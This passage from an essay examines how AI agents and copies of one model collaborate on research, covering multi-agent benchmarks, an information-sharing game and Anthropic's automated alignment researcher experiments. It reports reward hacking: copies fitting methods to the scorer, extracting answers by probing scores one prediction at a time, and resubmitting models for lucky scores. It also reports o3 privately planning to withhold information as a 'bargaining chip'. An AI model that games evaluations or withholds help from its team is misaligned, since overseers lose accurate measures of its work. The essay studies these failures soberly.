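Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after Epoch discounted improvements outside the task and adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which could make a lucky result look like progress, even though both had written in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Persistence helped the OpenAI model with a mathematical problem, where a proof either works or does not, but in noisy experiments it also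 gave these models more chances to produce a misleading number.

Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still scored below it. Giving Fable 5 the paper's text did not close the gap either. Much of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out the idea, and broad knowledge does little to help with that. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents make progress where success is easy to check, but not yet on more open-ended research.

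The test is limited evidence about breadth because it used a single human method from the same field as the problem, so the models did not have to connect distant subjects. Epoch also chose a method that had worked. Other researchers may have used as much computing on ideas that failed, and a typical human team might not have matched the paper either.

### Failures that nobody publishes

A published success shows that one system can make a connection, but not how often it tries and fails. The number of attempts is known in one case from February 2026, when OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of the First Proof challenge. It shared the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that at least five were probably correct, after the company withdrew its claim to a sixth.

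When OpenAI published ten more solutions in the summer, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, reported a rumor that the number was about 500, which would make the success rate 2 percent. For the October release, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives about 4,000 problems. By that count, the 372 results are about 9 percent of the attempts, and the problems that OpenAI says it solved completely are about 6 percent. The three rates are not directly comparable because the problems differed in difficulty.

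Even if the success rate is known, measuring what breadth contributed would require going through the failed attempts as well and counting how often the model turned to a distant field and how often this helped. A model that tries class field theory on a thousand geometry problems and succeeds once may still be very useful, but it has found one good connection by checking many bad ones, as Branwen's day-dreaming loop would.

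People's failed attempts are just as hard to count. Tsimerman published an account of his attempt with number fields only after the model had succeeded, and other mathematicians may have dropped the same idea without telling anyone.

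## Whether copies of one model coordinate at no cost

Mathematicians rarely tell one another when they drop an idea, so several may spend time on the same dead end. Copies of one AI model could avoid this by posting every failure where the others can read it. But they would still have to write and read those posts, because copies share weights but not context.

Suppose a laboratory starts five copies of a model to find out why a program keeps crashing. An hour later, one copy has read a log file and ruled out a memory fault. The weights stay fixed while the copies work, so the other four may go on testing the memory until they read a message with this result.

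### Teams with the same budget as one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and a way of organizing the work. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in a team worked separately, reported to a coordinating agent, debated as equals, or had both a coordinator and direct contact with one another. Each team as a whole had the same token budget as a single agent, so it could not do better just by using more tokens.

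The table shows a single agent's success rate on each set of tasks and the relative change in that rate for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
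| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the financial questions, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. The planning tasks have little work to divide. To make a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, a player looks up the recipe, moves the stone into a grid and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but every agent could see both immediately, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

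Kim and colleagues, whose revised paper is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. The effect is partly arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds 63 percent of the time can improve by at most 59 percent in relative terms. The office tasks in the table are an exception, because the best kind of team gained a little there even though a single agent was well above the threshold.

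The statistical support is weaker than the title suggests. Kim and colleagues had only six sets of tasks, so they treat the shrinking gain from extra agents as a pattern, not a confirmed effect. Only a different result holds up under their strictest test, that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well.

Teams used much of their token budget on exchanges between agents. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team with both a coordinator and direct contact took 44. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens, so a single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and teams with both had about 110. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, a little more slowly than the number of pairs in Brooks's count. By that curve, ten agents would need 157 turns and have about 31 tokens per turn.

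Agents that worked separately, without communicating, did no better. They succeeded on 37 percent of tasks, compared with 47 percent for a single agent, because no other agent caught their mistakes. They failed to use a fact established earlier in 24 percent of cases, versus 8 percent for teams with a coordinator.

### How many agents to use

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (November 2026) compared teams of 1 to 32 agents building the same web applications, such as a library system and a movie-booking site. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout.

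They call eight the most efficient size based on tokens per agent, which is a poor measure of efficiency. Suppose one agent uses 40,000 tokens to build a site and eight agents use 10,000 each. The average falls by three quarters, but the total doubles to 80,000. The experiment also did not measure how good the applications were, so it cannot show whether the extra tokens improved them.

Wu and colleagues measured quality separately. Their team of specialists, organized around a coordinator, completed 85.7 percent of the required functions in five applications, compared with 82.0 percent for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. With five applications, such a small difference in completed functions could easily be due to chance.

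Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one did alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) similarly finds that models that do well alone often do worse when they have to collaborate.

### When each agent has part of the information

In most of these tests, any agent could have looked up all the information. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave each agent a different part of the input, much as one copy might have read about fish oil and another about Raynaud's syndrome. Their 30 tasks were simple to state, such as finding the largest number in a list split among the agents. They ran each task with teams of 2 to 100 agents, and also with a single agent that had the whole input.

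They define the relative coordination cost as

1 − (team's success rate) / (single agent's success rate)

If a single agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and a team 41 percent, the cost is 1 − 41/80, or about 49 percent. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| What the agents had to do | Cost with 2 agents | Cost with 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Combine one result from each agent, such as its largest number | 15% | 46% |
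| Use data from neighboring agents, as in a running total | 31% | 80% |
| Reorganize all the data, as in sorting | 49% | 100% |

The input grew with the number of agents, so the single agent also had more to process. With fifty agents' worth of data, it succeeded on only 33 percent of the easiest tasks and 27 percent of the hardest. Large inputs are the usual reason for dividing information among agents, but even with this much data the single agent did better than the team.

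The measure is somewhat harsh because it counts how many agents submit the correct answer, whereas a research team needs only one member to get the answer and tell the others. The largest teams would still fail the sorting tasks by this looser standard, because no agent had the right answer.

The agents often chose sensibly whom to contact. When they had to find the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent. They had more trouble deciding when they knew enough to answer. In 37 percent of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, at least one agent submitted its answer too early, and one agent in a team of 100 answered after hearing from only 28 others. Another team of 100 gave twelve different answers to the same question because its agents, despite having identical weights, had seen different messages.

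### Agents that withhold help

Copies may also fail to cooperate when cooperation is free. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, April 2026) described a game in which ten agents running the same model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public list showed who held what. Agents could send a piece at no cost and still keep it. The researchers told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

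A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted finished about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent, while its weaker model o3-mini reached 50 percent.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all the requests, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could request information and finish tasks. When a program made all the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15 percent. Of o3's private notes, 39 percent included plans to withhold information or bargain, and one piece of information was described in the notes as "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans.

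The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17 percent when the program made the requests. The program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the low figure may reflect too many requests to handle rather than a tendency to withhold information.

The game may have encouraged rivalry, because each agent could see what the others had earned. Hiding this and some other information raised o3's output by 22 percent. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of what the simple program achieved. Telling the agents exactly what to do nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Copies of one model therefore don't necessarily pursue the same goal, but instructions and rewards can recover much of the lost output.

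### Nine copies of Claude on one research problem

Games and short tasks are only a rough guide to research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days on an open research problem. Each copy ran experiments in its own workspace, posted findings on a shared forum, stored its code where the others could use it, and sent its results to a server that returned a score.

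The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, which resembles the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score measures how much of the gap between the two models the training closes:

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the accuracy of the weak teacher, *s* is the accuracy of the strong model after the weak teacher trains it, and *c* is the accuracy the strong model would reach if it trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent, a score of 0.23 means 64.6 percent accuracy and a score of 0.97 means 79.4 percent.

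In the experiment, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of one model reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favors the copies in some ways. The people tuned existing methods, whereas the copies could invent new ones and check their score as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the repeated checks allowed the copies to fit their methods to the test. Some copies also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found such tricks.

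Tests on new data give a fairer idea of what the copies had discovered. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, both well above the human methods. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. That method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the one that scored 0.97 might have done better. The researchers also suspect that they measured the large model's own opinions too crudely for the method to work. But they warn that the copies tended to exploit features of the specific models and data they were given.

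### When copies have the same ideas

The copies reached 0.97 only when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine copies, given no suggestions, soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people.

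Wen and colleagues tracked this by sorting the ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy, a measure of how evenly the copies were spread among them. For nine copies, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all work on the same family, to 3.2 bits, when each works on a different one. The copies without suggestions clustered in families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

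Identical weights are a likely cause. Nine people with different educations and careers would probably begin with different ideas, while nine copies asked the same question tend to think of the same answers. The forum may have made this worse, because every copy could read about the same early success. The experiment cannot separate these causes, since both teams had the forum.

The copies did much worse when Wen and colleagues gave them a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand, which was also concentrated in a few families. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed order of work, from proposing an idea to analyzing the results, than when they decided for themselves. The fixed order stopped them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

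The copies also did better when every finding was in their own workspace, where they could browse, than when they had to search a database by keyword. A keyword search finds only what someone already thinks to look for, which was also the problem with the medical library in Swanson's case. Copies can duplicate a finding with almost no effort, but each still has to notice that it is relevant.

### The August follow-up

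Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) applied a similar system to ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They shared a forum, a ranking of methods and a survey of earlier research. Each of the ten resulting methods reduced the fault it targeted on a test the copies had not seen.

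The copies converged here too. About sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one 2023 paper. Scores kept rising even though the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, and giving five copies different ideas from human researchers did not improve their results. Variety probably matters more when the obvious idea is wrong. One possible reason for the contrast with April is that researchers had already published good remedies for these faults, so the obvious idea was often a good one.

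Chen and colleagues also tested what the forum contributed. On sycophancy, the copies closed 23.3 percent of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1 percent without it. In a separate test of the literature survey, they closed 29.4 percent with the survey and 20.7 percent without it. The two baselines, 23.3 and 29.4 percent, differ by about as much as the forum's apparent benefit, and each condition was run only once, so the forum may have helped more or less than these figures suggest.

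The human comparison was larger this time, with 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers addressed. But the copies' method was the best of about 150 attempts, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimizing the same automated audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate its success. But working directly on the large model avoids having to transfer a method from small models, which failed when the researchers tried it in April.

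### Which costs disappeared

Copies of one model do not have to be taught the same thing separately, as people do, and a tenth copy of Claude would have cost about $22 an hour. Each copy could run another copy's code unchanged, and the system recorded failed experiments that human researchers would rarely publish. The information-sharing game showed that bargaining disappears with some models but not with others.

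Copies of one model still have to summarize what they know, read what the others report and judge whether they have heard enough. This work comes from dividing the information, so identical weights do not remove it. A team also gains little on a task whose steps must follow one another.

Using copies of one model creates a new problem, since copies are less likely than people to supply an idea that their colleagues lack. Mixing different models might help, and Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on web research. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Without a coordinator, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. But web research mainly requires agents to find things, so we can't infer much from these results about whether different models would have different research ideas.

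Checking the work also takes more effort as copies produce more of it. An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods in the August study for cheating and found 39 cases. In most of them, a copy had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Human researchers also cheat this way, but a person could not have read all the records.

### What small budgets and older models leave open

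Comparing a team with a single agent on equal budgets shows which uses computing more efficiently, but it leaves out speed, which Noam Brown gave as the reason for using teams. Kim and colleagues' budgets were also tiny, at 4,800 tokens for an entire team. OpenAI's 10,000 agents used an average of 13 million tokens each on the Navier–Stokes problem. Agents with budgets that large can exchange long messages and still have plenty of tokens left for thinking.

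The models are also old. The most capable ones in Kim and colleagues' experiments were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and *SILO-BENCH* used only models that anyone can download. Newer models may be better at judging when they have enough information. They can also do more alone, so a team has less to add.

The Claude experiments used newer models and far larger budgets, but Wen and colleagues did not compare their nine copies with a single copy given all 800 hours. Their result therefore shows that a team of copies can make progress on a research problem, but not that the team needs less computing than a single agent.

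### Merging what copies have learned

Patel expected copies to merge what they learn into one system, which would avoid much of the reading and writing. Developers do merge models, but mostly models that they have trained separately on different skills. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

*W* = *W*₀ + λ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … )

*W*₀ is the weights that all the specialists started from, each Δ is the change that one specialist's training made, and λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. *ACLArena* (2026) explains that averaging makes sense because the specialists share a starting model. Copies of one model meet this condition automatically.

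The changes can conflict. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, training on websites raises it to 0.58, and training on phone apps lowers it to 0.44. With λ at one half, the merged weight is 0.51, close to where it began, and both skills may suffer. One remedy, TIES-Merge, finds the dominant direction of change for each weight and ignores changes in the other direction. The merged weight would then stay near 0.58, which preserves the website skill but weakens the phone skill.

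UI-Venus-1.5, an agent that operates screens, combines three merged specialists, one for locating items on the screen, one for using websites and one for using phones. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the merged agent can be worse than a specialist at some tasks, but the developers accepted this to get one agent that could do all three jobs without training it from scratch. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) tries to reduce such losses by giving more weight to skills that the specialists have but the merged model has lost.

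Merging weights in this way would not have helped the nine copies of Claude, because their weights never changed. Everything they discovered was in their contexts, their files or the forum. *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice* (2026) describes a method closer to what Patel had in mind. A separate network turns the internal states of several agents into a small change to another agent's weights, so the agents can pass on their reasoning without writing it out.

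Even if this worked for research findings, the receiving agent might still have to write out its reasoning to combine them, as Balesni and colleagues' models did with newly learned facts.
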